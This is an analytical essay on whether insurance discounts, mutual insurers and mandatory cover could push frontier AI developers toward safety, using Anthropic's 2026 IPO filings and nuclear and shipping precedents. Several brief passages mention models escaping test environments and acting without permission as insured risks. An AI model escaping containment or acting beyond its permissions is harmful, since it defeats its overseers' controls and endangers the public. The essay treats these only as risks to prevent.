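Anthropic has had to reveal more because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. On October 26, it filed the prospectus that US law requires, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that even the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers might also lack the expertise to cover one, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover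 a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company also concedes its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

Lawyers write these warnings broadly because shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out, so the more specific disclosures are more useful. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic faces rising costs for directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance and has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay other people's losses without limit. Insurance policies do have limits, so Anthropic would have to pay any part of an indemnity claim above its policy's limit itself.

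According to Sellers, insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which resolved claims that it had downloaded and kept pirated copies of their books. CSIS describes the money as coming from Anthropic's balance sheet, but a source told the Financial Times in 2025 that the company was partly using its own funds, which suggests that insurers paid something. Even if they paid $300 million, the highest reported figure for OpenAI's coverage, Anthropic would have had to pay the other 80% itself.

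### What a discount would save

No frontier developer appears to have published its premium, and no insurer appears to have published a discount for meeting an AI safety standard, so this estimate uses assumed figures. If a developer buys $300 million of cover at an annual premium of 3% of that limit, it pays $9 million a year. A 20% discount for passing an audit would save it $1.8 million a year.

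A full year's saving of $1.8 million would equal about 0.01% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion, which is roughly $184 million a day, or $1.8 million every 14 minutes.

With $20 billion of cover at the same rate, the premium would be $600 million and the discount $120 million. The discount equals about 0.7% of the first-half revenue, or 16 hours of revenue at the third-quarter pace. A finance department would notice that amount, since it is enough to employ 200 safety researchers at $600,000 each.

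The 3% premium rate and the 20% discount could both be far off. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, while Trout expects cover for frontier AI catastrophes to cost more than 10%. Real discounts also vary widely. AIG gave a 25% discount for a security certificate in 1997, and Zurich charged 90% less to insure a new double-walled fuel tank in Michigan than to insure the oldest single-walled ones. The table applies a range of rates to the two amounts of cover.

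| Cover | Rate on line | Premium | Saving at 20% off | Saving at 90% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 0.5% | $1.5 million | $0.3 million | $1.4 million |
| $300 million | 3% | $9 million | $1.8 million | $8.1 million |
| $300 million | 10% | $30 million | $6 million | $27 million |
| $20 billion | 0.5% | $100 million | $20 million | $90 million |
| $20 billion | 3% | $600 million | $120 million | $540 million |
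| $20 billion | 10% | $2 billion | $400 million | $1.8 billion |

A discount on $300 million of cover would be too small to matter to a company of Anthropic's size under any plausible combination of premium rate and discount. Several combinations would make it matter with $20 billion of cover, but nobody now sells a developer that much, and a developer would have little reason to buy it voluntarily. At a 3% premium rate, the policy would cost $480 million a year even after a 20% discount, and the developer could save all of that by not buying it. The larger discounts would therefore influence a developer mainly if a law required it to insure.

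### What the standard would cost

A developer that cares only about money will adopt a safety standard if

discount + other insurance rewards + uninsured losses avoided > cost of controls and audits + profit lost to delays

The "uninsured losses avoided" are what a developer would save by being safer even if its insurer gave it no reward. Suppose the standard would cut the yearly chance of a $1.5 billion loss from 2% to 1%. A developer with $300 million of cover would pay the other $1.2 billion itself, so the standard would save it $12 million a year on average. That is nearly seven times the $1.8 million discount. For a large developer with little insurance, liability provides most of the financial incentive to be safer.

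Suppose the controls and audits cost $10 million a year and don't delay anything. The developer would adopt the standard because it gains $13.8 million from doing so, but it would have adopted it without the discount too. If there are no other insurance rewards, the discount changes the decision only when the standard costs between $12 million and $13.8 million.

Delays can easily cost more than everything else in the calculation. If Anthropic lost 5% of its revenue to competitors while a new model was late, and half of that revenue would have been profit, it would lose about $4.6 million in profit a day at its third-quarter pace. The yearly discount on $300 million of cover would pay for about nine hours of delay. A 30-day delay would cost $138 million, ten times the combined value of the discount and the avoided losses.

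The larger policy gives the developer a stronger incentive. The insurer would bear the whole $1.5 billion loss, so the developer would no longer save anything by avoiding it. But the $120 million discount would cover the $10 million of direct costs and about 24 days of delay. If the delay cost 20% of revenue instead of 5%, the same discount would cover only six days.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much a delay costs, but falling behind seems to be expensive. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) links the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with competitors' in practical use, though he also mentions a possible seasonal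 dip. Each percentage point of growth over the second quarter was worth $116 million of revenue in the third quarter alone, nearly as much as the yearly discount on $20 billion of cover.

A delay can also waste computing power. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay about $69.8 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, in the 12 months from September 30, 2026. If a postponed training run left 1% of that capacity idle for a month, the company would waste about $58 million. It could avoid some of that waste by using the chips to serve customers or run safety tests.

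Developers sometimes accept delays. Sellers (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. Such a decision presumably depends on much more than the company's insurance bill. The request for mandatory checks also makes financial sense, because a delay costs less when competitors have to wait too. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. The cost of delay therefore seems to depend heavily on what rivals do.

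Many useful precautions don't delay a release, though, such as keeping better logs, checking that test environments have no route to the internet, and reporting escapes to the insurer. A modest discount might persuade a developer to take precautions like these, especially if the developer was already considering them. It probably won't persuade a developer to hold back a finished model for two months because of a worrying test result.

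### Rewards other than a lower price

A higher coverage limit is worth little to a very rich company. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so another $300 million of cover would equal about 0.2% of its cash. The extra cover could still appeal to a company that wants to show shareholders steady earnings.

Removing an exclusion could be worth more than the discount. Suppose a developer's $300 million policy excludes harm from models that act without permission, and such harm has a 1% chance each year of using up the whole limit. Removing the exclusion is then worth $3 million a year on average, compared with $1.8 million for the discount. The value rises with the limit but cannot exceed the limit multiplied by the chance of a claim.

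Executives may care more about their own directors' and officers' (D&O) cover. It can protect their savings when shareholders sue them, and they are often the people who decide whether to delay a model. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, whose law generally stops a company from reimbursing its directors for settling lawsuits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf. The company may buy insurance for those settlements, so insurance can cover a loss that the company itself cannot. Few experienced directors would join the board of a listed company without D&O cover.

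Directors and officers (D&O) cover becomes more important when a company sells shares to the public, because it then has many more shareholders who can sue. *IPO hopefuls face a tougher test of AI claims and D&O limits* (Snape, 2026) reports an insurance executive's advice that brokers should help companies review their cover well before an offering. Anthropic was still going through the offering process when it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17. A D&O insurer could offer it a policy without an AI exclusion, or with a higher limit, in return for adopting an audited safety standard. W.R. Berkley's AI exclusion would leave an AI developer's directors with almost no cover, so removing it would be a real reward.

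However, D&O insurers have the same leverage over executives in other industries and, as Baker and Griffith found, often fail to use it. The claims they cover come mainly from shareholders, who sue when a company misleads them or its share price collapses. An insurer trying to prevent those claims might push a developer to be more honest with investors about its risks, which would be useful, but it could also advise the developer to make fewer safety promises. And since 2022, Delaware has allowed captives to provide this kind of cover, so a developer could use one if outside insurers ask for too much.

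Customers could apply the most financial pressure. CSIS says that businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers who cannot prove they have the right insurance. If Anthropic lost customers who provide 1% of its revenue this way, it would lose about $170 million a quarter, which is more than it would save in a whole year from a premium discount on $20 billion of cover. Insurers could use this pressure by refusing ordinary business insurance to any developer that did not meet a safety standard.

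Customers usually ask for a certificate showing a limit of a few million dollars, and developers can buy that much cover without a special audit. If one insurer demanded an audit, a developer could go to another. Large customers also have only a handful of frontier developers to choose from, and might drop the insurance clause rather than lose access to the model they prefer. This reward could be very large only if most insurers withheld cover from unaudited developers and most customers refused to make exceptions.

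### Why rich companies insure themselves

A rich company can avoid paying for an insurer's expenses and profit by covering its own losses. Suppose these charges make up half of the $9 million premium in the earlier example. A developer that insured itself could then save up to $4.5 million a year, two and a half times the saving from the 20% discount. But it would take on the risk of losing $300 million, which Anthropic could easily pay from its cash.

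Some companies set aside money informally and pay losses as they occur. Others create a captive, an insurer that collects premiums from its owner, invests them and pays the owner's claims. According to *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026), oil and gas companies pioneered captives about 50 years ago to cover disasters such as spills. There are now more than 6,000 captives worldwide, and they write about $240 billion in premiums. The rating agency AM Best says the roughly 150 US captives it rates saved their owners more than $8 billion over five years.

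Michael Serricchio, who runs the broker Marsh's captives business in the United States and Canada, told Naik that he expects companies to use captives widely to insure AI data centers. He has an interest in that forecast because Marsh sells advice on captives, and he declined to name any companies. The risks he listed include some liability but come mainly from building and operating data centers, so his account is not evidence that any developer has a captive for harm done by its models. OpenAI's reported discussions in 2025 remain the closest example.

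A captive can't reward its owner with a discount, because the owner would be moving money between its own accounts. Self-insurance avoids moral hazard, since the developer keeps the full benefit of every loss it prevents, but it leaves no outsider with money at stake and the right to inspect. Reinsurance could bring one in. A reinsurer covering the captive's losses above, say, $1 billion could require an audit as a condition of that cover.

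Some rich companies buy insurance anyway. Trout points to research that attributes this to insurers' services, such as help with preventing losses and handling claims. A company that faces one big lawsuit every few years may find it cheaper to use an insurer's claims team than to keep its own. Trout calls this gain a specialization effect and distinguishes it from the claim that insurance makes companies safer, since a company can save money on lawyers without becoming more careful.

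Claims handling is probably the easier service to sell to a frontier developer. Anthropic's doubts about insurers' expertise suggest it wouldn't expect one to teach it much about controlling its models. But an insurer that covered several developers could learn things that no single developer knows, such as how often test environments fail and which alarms detect an escape. It would also have a reason to pay for research. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of car insurers that invested in headlight design and could profit from the predictable fall in their losses. A developer might accept an inspection to get such knowledge, even if it didn't care about the discount.

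### Which developers could pay for a disaster

A developer that can pay for the harm it causes already has a financial reason to prevent it. Trout judged in December 2025 that frontier developers were probably not judgment-proof for losses that private insurers could cover, and the companies have much more money now than they did then. *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (Semafor, October 2025) reported that OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors and Anthropic $32 billion. A year later, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had most of it. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equaled nearly 5% of what it had raised by October 2025, but about 1% of the cash it had a year later.

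Anthropic could pay a $20 billion judgment with about 15% of its cash. A $100 billion judgment would take about three-quarters of its cash and leave around $31 billion, less than half of what it owes for computing and infrastructure over the 12 months from September 2026. The company could still meet those bills if customers kept paying, since its revenue at the third-quarter pace is about $68 billion a year. But a disaster that led to such a large judgment would probably drive many customers away.

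Mowshowitz argues that the company's $80 billion loss in the first half of the year came mostly from an accounting change caused by its rising share value, and that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Neither result much affects whether it could pay a claim of a few billion dollars.

Anthropic's long-term commitments could matter more to victims of a larger disaster. AdValorem puts them at about $895.4 billion, of which roughly $213.8 billion is in deals that Anthropic may be able to end or that depend on conditions not yet met. If the company went bankrupt, its computing suppliers could claim damages for broken contracts alongside the people it had harmed. Suppose it had $60 billion left, owed victims $100 billion, and faced $300 billion in suppliers' claims with the same legal priority. The victims would get $15 billion,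 or 15 cents for each dollar owed.

Shareholders have more to lose than the company's cash. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic could go public at a value of more than $1 trillion. Bankruptcy would destroy nearly all of that value, so the owners have a strong reason to avoid a $200 billion disaster even though the company could not pay for it in cash. This makes the judgment-proof problem less serious for deterrence than for compensation. Once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, though, the owners lose nothing more if it gets worse.

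OpenAI looks less able to pay, although the public figures are older. It had $13.07 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts verified by the Financial Times and described by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A $20 billion judgment would have been about as large as that year's operating loss. OpenAI could probably have raised the money from investors in a good year, but they may be much less willing to invest just after an accident that exposes the company to more lawsuits. Unless its finances have improved greatly since 2025, OpenAI seems the developer most likely to have trouble paying a judgment in the tens of billions.

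Google can pay more easily because it has a large business outside AI. Its parent, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so it could have paid a $20 billion judgment from less than three months' earnings. Axios reported in June that Google planned to raise another $80 billion for its AI expansion. Some of that will go into data centers, which Google can't quickly turn into cash, but it is still the least likely of these developers to be judgment-proof for a loss below $100 billion.

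SpaceX owns xAI, but a parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts. If SpaceX keeps its AI business in a separate company, victims might be able to collect only from that company, unless they could show that SpaceX itself was at fault. The amount they could collect might therefore depend more on the corporate structure than on SpaceX's total wealth. An insurer or a court would need to know which company trains the model, which sells it, and which owns the assets.

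The leading developers mostly don't need insurance to make them face the cost of harm when losses are no more than a few billion dollars. Several of them might be unable to pay for losses in the hundreds of billions, but private insurers could not pay either. Insurance therefore has a narrower role in remedying judgment-proofness among the largest developers than Shavell's model might suggest. An insurer with enough influence over a developer could still correct other problems, such as overconfident managers or a race to release models.

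### Smaller developers and deployers

A startup with $5 million in yearly revenue might buy $10 million of cover at the same 3% rate. Its premium would be $300,000, and a 20% discount would save $60,000, or 1.2% of revenue. That share is more than 400 times what Anthropic would save on $300 million of cover at its third-quarter revenue pace. If certification cost the startup less than $60,000 a year, the discount alone would pay for it.

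The other rewards also matter more to a small company. A policy with a $10 million limit could keep it in business after a lawsuit that would barely affect Anthropic, and a corporate customer can easily replace a small supplier that has no insurance. Small companies also have fewer security specialists, so they are more likely to learn something new from an insurer's advice.

Many small companies could not pay a large court judgment, so a startup with $1 million in assets has little reason to buy $10 million of protection unless a customer demands it. Those that do buy insurance will mostly want cover for the losses their customers worry about, such as leaked data and mistaken payments.

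Deployers have a further reason to insure because frontier developers' contracts usually cap the developers' liability. CSIS therefore expects much of the cost of a model's failure to fall on the businesses that use it. Insurers could prevent many ordinary losses by giving those businesses better terms for limiting their agents' permissions. They could also offer better terms for choosing a model from a developer that had passed a safety audit. A developer that had not passed, when its rivals had, might lose sales worth far more than any discount on its own policy. This would work only if the audits found real differences in safety and insurers adjusted deployers' premiums enough to affect which model they bought.

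## Cover reserved for members: mutual insurers and safety rules

A developer that ignores a safety standard loses nothing if it can still buy the same cover as one that follows it. Commercial insurers sell to anyone they expect to profit from, so a developer that one insurer refuses can try another, use a captive insurer or go without. Cover can reward adopters alone only if other developers can't get an equivalent elsewhere. Economists call a benefit that members share and outsiders can't get a club good.

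US nuclear plants and ocean-going ships come closest to this arrangement. Most get cover from mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders, and must follow common rules to keep it. Trout finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as effective private regulators involve mutuals. Members gain directly when losses fall, and they usually know more about each other's work than an outside insurer could.

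### Nuclear plants

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That December, US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects and grades their plants. A year later, they formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to the plants and income lost while they are shut. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, and its guidance lists NEIL as the only provider. The rating agency AM Best reported in June 2026 that NEIL underwrites essentially all the property insurance of US nuclear utilities.

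After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. INPO sends about 20 inspectors to each nuclear site for two weeks every two years. A third are permanent staff, and the rest are on loan from other utilities. They grade the site from 1 (best) to 5, and a 5 triggers a shutdown. INPO's president then announces every site's grade at a private meeting of the utilities' chief executives, where anyone whose plant got a 4 must explain why.

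NEIL charges lower premiums to sites with top grades. It also requires plant owners to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and the commission found that no owner had ever tried the second option. At that time, NEIL could read the grades only at INPO's office. According to INPO's *The Role of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (2025), members have since authorized INPO to give NEIL copies of the full evaluation reports.

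*Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Clark, 2015), a filing to the regulator, includes NEIL's 2014–15 policy for the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant. NEIL cancels the policy automatically if INPO suspends or cancels the plant's membership and nobody tells NEIL within five business days. If the plant does report the change, NEIL's board can still cancel with 60 days' notice. NEIL can also raise the premium or deductible of a plant that breaks one of NEIL's own mandatory safety rules, or suspend cover for damage that following the rule would have prevented. A plant whose cover NEIL has suspended must still help pay for other members' accidents.

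The South Texas premium was $4.8 million for cover of up to $1.5 billion per accident, or about 0.3% of the limit. A 20% discount for a good grade would have saved less than $1 million. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to an INPO executive interviewed in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). So a well-run plant probably saves much more by avoiding shutdowns than it does on insurance. Losing cover is a more serious threat than losing the discount, because the plant's license requires cover.

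There is good evidence that plants became safer after 1979. The oil spill commission reports fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. But the government also tightened regulation after Three Mile Island, and every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. The commission's best example of INPO's power doesn't involve insurance. INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in December 1984, including workers asleep on the job. The plant kept running until the regulator shut it in 1987, and INPO's criticism of the owner's recovery plan then contributed to several executives losing their jobs.

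NEIL mainly covers the plant owners' own losses, while a separate system under the Price-Anderson Act covers harm to the public. Insurers can apply similar methods to that harm. Trout explains that American Nuclear Insurers, which is owned by investors rather than plants, employs nuclear engineers who assign a rating during inspections, and it uses that rating to adjust its liability premiums. In Europe, the board of the liability mutual ELINI agreed in 2011 to tie members' contributions to the results of site surveys.

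### Ships

Shipowners insure their liability for oil spills, injured crew and damaged docks through mutuals called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. Twelve of these clubs form the International Group, which covers about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025).

A shipowner's own club pays the first $10 million of a claim, and all the clubs share the next $90 million, according to West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2025/26*. The clubs buy reinsurance together for larger claims. UK P&I Club's *Circular 22.25* gives the main program's upper limit as $2.35 billion for 2026/27, with another $1 billion of shared cover above that.

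Since each club helps pay for the others' worst accidents, the clubs agree on what they will cover. For example, according to the Shipowners' Club's *Rule Changes 2026*, in 2024 the clubs stopped sharing losses that a shipowner had signed away the right to recover from someone else. The Shipowners' Club changed its own rules to match the next year. This rule protects the clubs' money and has little to do with safety, but a safety rule could spread in the same way.

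The main safety rule is that a ship must generally stay "in class" with a classification society the club approves. A classification society is a private body that sets technical standards for hulls and machinery and inspects ships against them. Clubs also generally require owners to carry out the repairs the society orders and to comply with the safety laws of the country where the ship is registered. An owner who breaks these rules can lose cover for claims that arise during the breach. Clubs also do their own checks, and Shipowners' Club's *2026 Club Rules* (2026) provide for vessel surveys and management audits.

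An owner who dislikes a club's demands can't easily move to a more lenient club. The clubs' agreement limits how far one can undercut another to win its members. Leaving can also be expensive, because the club may ask a departing owner for a "release call" to settle the owner's share of claims still to come. For the 2024/25 policy year, West P&I's *Class 1 (P&I) and Class 2 (FD&D)* set the release call at 15% of the owner's estimated total premium.

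Ports and customers make it hard for shipowners to go without this cover. International conventions require most large ships to carry a government certificate proving they have insurance for fuel spills. The club supplies the evidence for this certificate on a "blue card". Lloyd's List's *$750m pool deficit is spectre at renewal round feast* reports that the clubs issued blue cards for 85% of the world fleet in one renewal round. European Union ports can expel an uninsured ship. Many oil companies that charter tankers insist on an International Group club by name, and banks usually make club cover a condition of a ship mortgage.

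The 2012 sanctions on Iran showed how much a shipowner can lose without this cover, but some owners have since managed without it. In December 2022, Western governments barred their insurers from covering Russian crude sold above a price cap. Hundreds of mostly older tankers kept carrying it with Russian insurance or cover that nobody could verify, and ports in India and China continued to accept many of them. Exclusion from the clubs only works if the ports and buyers that a shipowner needs refuse ships with other insurance.

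It is harder to tell whether club rules prevent accidents. The world lost more than 200 large ships a year in the early 1990s and now loses a few dozen, but navigation equipment, port inspections and international safety rules all improved over the same period. Membership doesn't guarantee safety. The *Dali* was in class and belonged to an International Group club when it lost power and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024. US investigators traced the power loss to a loose wire.

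### A mutual owned by AI developers

Suppose five equally large AI developers form a mutual that covers each of them for liability losses of up to $1.5 billion, and each pays a fifth of every loss. One developer could take a precaution that costs $10 million a year and cuts its yearly chance of a full loss from 2% to 1%. This would save an average of $15 million a year in losses, so a developer that insured itself would take it. In the mutual, the developer would get only $3 million of the saving, and the other four would share the other $12 million.

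Joining would therefore make members less careful if they didn't monitor each other. But the other four would gain $12 million a year if the developer took the precaution. They could make the precaution a condition of membership, or charge any member that refuses an extra $8 million a year, paid to the others. With that charge, the developer would lose $7 million by taking the precaution and $8 million by refusing.

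A commercial insurer would have an even larger stake, since it would bear the whole loss. A mutual's advantage is that its owners know what to look for. Staff who run a developer's own hacking tests would probably know how a rival's test environment might fail. Trout suggests developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as utilities lend theirs to INPO. The mutual could also warn every member after an accident. INPO posts useful lessons on a private website after removing the plant's name. With only five developers in the mutual, though, the others might still guess whose accident it was.

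With only five members, the mutual's losses would vary widely from year to year. If each member has an independent 2% chance of a full loss each year, the mutual pays out $150 million a year on average, but it has losses in only about one year in ten. Each loss costs every member $300 million. Each member would pay $30 million a year to cover the average. If the mutual could also demand ten times that amount after a disaster, as NEIL can, it would raise $1.5 billion, enough for one loss.

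AM Best says that NEIL aims to have enough money for two losses at the full limit and has never used its power to demand more from members. The AI mutual would need $3 billion, or $600 million from each member, to cover two such losses. Anthropic could easily pay that. But NEIL also requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral, and a developer with heavy losses might find a similar rule harder to meet.

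The losses might also happen at the same time, for example if attackers found a method that worked on every member's models. Five full losses would cost $7.5 billion. The shipping clubs buy reinsurance for their largest claims, but AI developers would struggle to do the same. Insurers told Trout that even a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover might cost 6% to 10% of the limit, and he expects hardly anyone to offer much more than $500 million.

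### Secrets and votes

Nuclear utilities have fewer secrets to protect from each other than AI developers do. Their plants use a small number of known designs, and many of the utilities have traditionally served separate regions. Oil companies are more like AI developers because they have technical secrets to protect. The official in charge of US offshore drilling told the oil spill commission that an INPO for oil might fail if inspections exposed those secrets to competitors. An AI engineer on loan to inspect a rival could learn a training method worth far more than any insurance saving.

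The mutual could avoid this by using its own inspectors and telling members only the grade and the fixes required. INPO had about 250 technical staff when the commission studied it, and it matched industry pay. The same number of AI specialists at $600,000 each would cost $150 million a year, or $30 million per member, as much as the insurance itself. A smaller team would probably be enough for five companies. But permanent inspectors would gradually fall behind the latest methods, which would weaken the main argument for a mutual.

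Members would also vote on their own rules. A 30-day safety review before each major release would cost the five members $690 million a year, at the assumed $138 million per delay and one release a year each. They would vote against it, because even a review that prevented every insured loss would save only $150 million. They might vote differently if the rule delayed all their releases at the same time, but a developer outside the mutual could still take their customers.

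Like other insurers, the members would have little reason to prevent harm above the policy limit. They could also write rules that are cheap for them to follow but expensive for a smaller competitor. INPO's board also consists mostly of utility executives, but it works alongside a government regulator that can close plants, and its members all know that one meltdown could turn the public against every reactor. AI developers might come to fear a similar backlash after a serious accident. Until then, an outside reinsurer, or independent directors who can veto weaker rules, would impose some discipline on the mutual.

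### Legal forms and antitrust

Developers could create an ordinary mutual insurer, a captive that they own together, or a risk retention group, which US law has allowed for most kinds of liability since 1986. A risk retention group's members must own it and face similar liability risks. The group needs a charter from only one state to operate in all of them, but state guaranty funds don't protect its policyholders if it fails. Its members also can't exclude a company solely to gain a competitive advantage over it, so they would need safety criteria that a rival could meet. NEIL is instead a Bermuda company licensed only there and in Delaware.

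Antitrust law would limit what the members could agree on. US federal law exempts much of the insurance business where states regulate it, but the exemption does not cover boycotts and might not protect an agreement among developers to delay their products. The European Commission investigated the shipping clubs' agreements in 2010 and closed the case two years later without finding a violation. AI developers would probably want similar reassurance in advance, and the oil spill commission expected the same of oil companies.

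### What a holdout would lose

A well-funded developer that stayed out of the mutual would lose very little at first. With the same 2% risk, its losses would average $30 million a year, the same amount it would have paid the mutual. It would face an occasional bill of $1.5 billion instead of more frequent bills of $300 million, but a company as rich as Anthropic could pay either. It would miss the mutual's warnings, but it would keep its secrets and avoid the inspections.

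New nuclear companies are making a similar choice. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Of the other eight, Oklo hoped to join and Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Some of this reluctance may fade once the companies need commercial insurance, since insurers use INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. For now, most of them have little to insure, so staying out of the program has few drawbacks.

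Exclusion would cost a rich holdout more if someone it depends on demanded proof of the mutual's cover:

| Who demands proof | Why they might | How the holdout could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | To recover their own losses | Buy a small commercial policy |
| Lenders | To protect their loans | Show its cash or pay more interest |
| The law | To protect the public | Use a captive, if the law allows it |

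Customers would have to name the insurers they accept, as oil companies do. An oil company that charters a tanker has good reason to do this, because a spill could damage its own terminal and reputation. A business that buys access to an AI model has no similar reason to insist on the mutual, because ordinary policies can cover the losses it worries about. Governments might insist on it, since they would have to deal with a catastrophe. A developer outside the mutual could then find membership worthwhile if it wanted large defense contracts.

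Lenders have the most influence over developers that borrow heavily or rely on others to borrow for them. If banks charged an extra 0.1 percentage points on $50 billion of data center loans because the developer using the buildings did not belong to the mutual, the loans would cost $50 million more a year. Banks might do this to a developer that was already losing money, but they would have little reason to do it to a company as rich as Anthropic, because a loss large enough to bankrupt it would be far above the mutual's limit.

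A legal requirement to carry insurance would be the hardest to avoid, as it is for nuclear plants, but new insurers may emerge to provide the required cover. When the United States began enforcing stricter proof of cover for oil spills in 1994, the P&I clubs refused to provide the guarantees, and specialist companies sold them instead. Trout expects companies such as Google and Microsoft to use their own captives if a law requiring AI insurance permits it. For exclusion from the mutual to harm these companies, the law would have to reject captives and demand more cover than other insurers are willing to sell. The mutual's members would then have considerable power over who could compete with them, so an outsider would need to decide who may join.

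## Proposals to require frontier developers to insure

A developer has little reason to insure against a catastrophe it could not pay for, because much of the premium would go toward damages it would never have paid itself. Weil therefore doubts that a market for such insurance will develop unless a law requires developers to buy it.

Richer developers have another reason not to insure, because expensive cover and inspections would add costs that their rivals avoid. Trout sees a legal requirement as the simplest remedy, because it would bind all the leading developers at once. It would also protect insurers from being "too successful", since a customer that an insurer has helped to become safer might otherwise decide that it no longer needs the policy.

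### Trout's two mandates

In his December 2025 paper, Trout contrasts a mandate that he thinks would do little good with one that he favors.

| | Broad, shallow and permissive | Narrow, deep and restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, including small accidents | Specific catastrophic harms |
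| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for failures of critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction or system-wide failures of AI agents |
| Eligible insurers | Almost any, including captives | Highly rated insurers, and no captive that covers only its owner |

Under the first mandate, he expects several specialty insurers to compete for the business. Some would underprice the risk and learn about it only as losses occurred. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it. Even where the law forbade such exclusions, a $100 million policy covering every kind of harm would not justify a team devoted to the worst harms. One industry insider told him that an insurer might at best set up a working group.

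The second mandate leaves out small accidents because customers and ordinary liability already push developers to prevent them. It applies to only a few companies, so an insurer can study each one closely. The high limit is meant to make it too dangerous for the insurer to wait for claims. The ban on exclusions is necessary because insurers would otherwise exclude the harms the law targets.

Trout gives two reasons for barring captives. A captive would not correct its owner's overconfidence or slow the owner's race with competitors. The largest companies would also all use captives, leaving smaller developers to look for cover in a market with hardly any other customers. The rating rule is meant to keep the insurer from giving in when developers press it for a lower price.

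Nobody sells the cover that these proposals would require. To keep the shortage from halting AI development, Trout proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer and threatening them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. In such an association, the state has insurers pool their money to cover a risk that they would refuse individually. The association would charge developers more than a mutual, which returns any surplus to its members, and would probably invest less in prevention.

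Anthropic could pay a $2 billion loss with less than 2% of its cash. For a company with that much cash, a requirement to insure would help mainly by giving an outside insurer a financial stake in the company's safety and the right to inspect it.

### Insurers in place of paid verifiers

Weil starts from a different policy idea, the independent verification organization (IVO). The government would set safety goals and license private IVOs to check whether developers meet them. Because the developer would usually choose and pay its IVO, Weil sees the same conflict of interest as in credit ratings before 2008, when bond issuers could shop for a lenient agency. An IVO that wants a developer's business next year has a reason to go easy on it.

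The government could revoke the license of a lenient IVO. But it would need enough expertise to recognize a bad assessment, and Weil points out that the case for IVOs rests on the government's lack of that expertise. Manufacturers also pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products, but he thinks that works because the buyers are usually the ones who would get hurt. Much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who are not the developers' customers.

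He would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and let insurers handle verification. Insurers could employ the same specialists as an IVO or hire an independent firm. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, and insurers would write safety rules into their policies.

The insurer might be stricter than an IVO because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. Suppose a developer wants $2 billion of cover and has an 8% chance of a full loss each year, but a lenient assessment puts the chance at 4%. An IVO that gives the lenient assessment still earns its fee. An insurer that relies on it and charges $120 million a year would pay an average of $160 million a year in claims, losing $40 million.

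That loss would usually take a while to appear. With an 8% yearly risk, the insurer has about a two-thirds chance of going five years without a claim, and its managers might collect bonuses for all five. It might also pass most of the risk to reinsurers. Weil accepts that bearing risk is not enough to make insurers good verifiers, so he would also require them to hold adequate capital and make the developer bear part of each loss.

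Insurers would set the premium from facts they could observe before any loss, such as training compute, test results and deployment. An insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor in a catastrophe too large to affect the premium. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and have the government monitor the largest risks. Insurers already file their rates and policy forms with state regulators, so there is a precedent for requiring disclosure.

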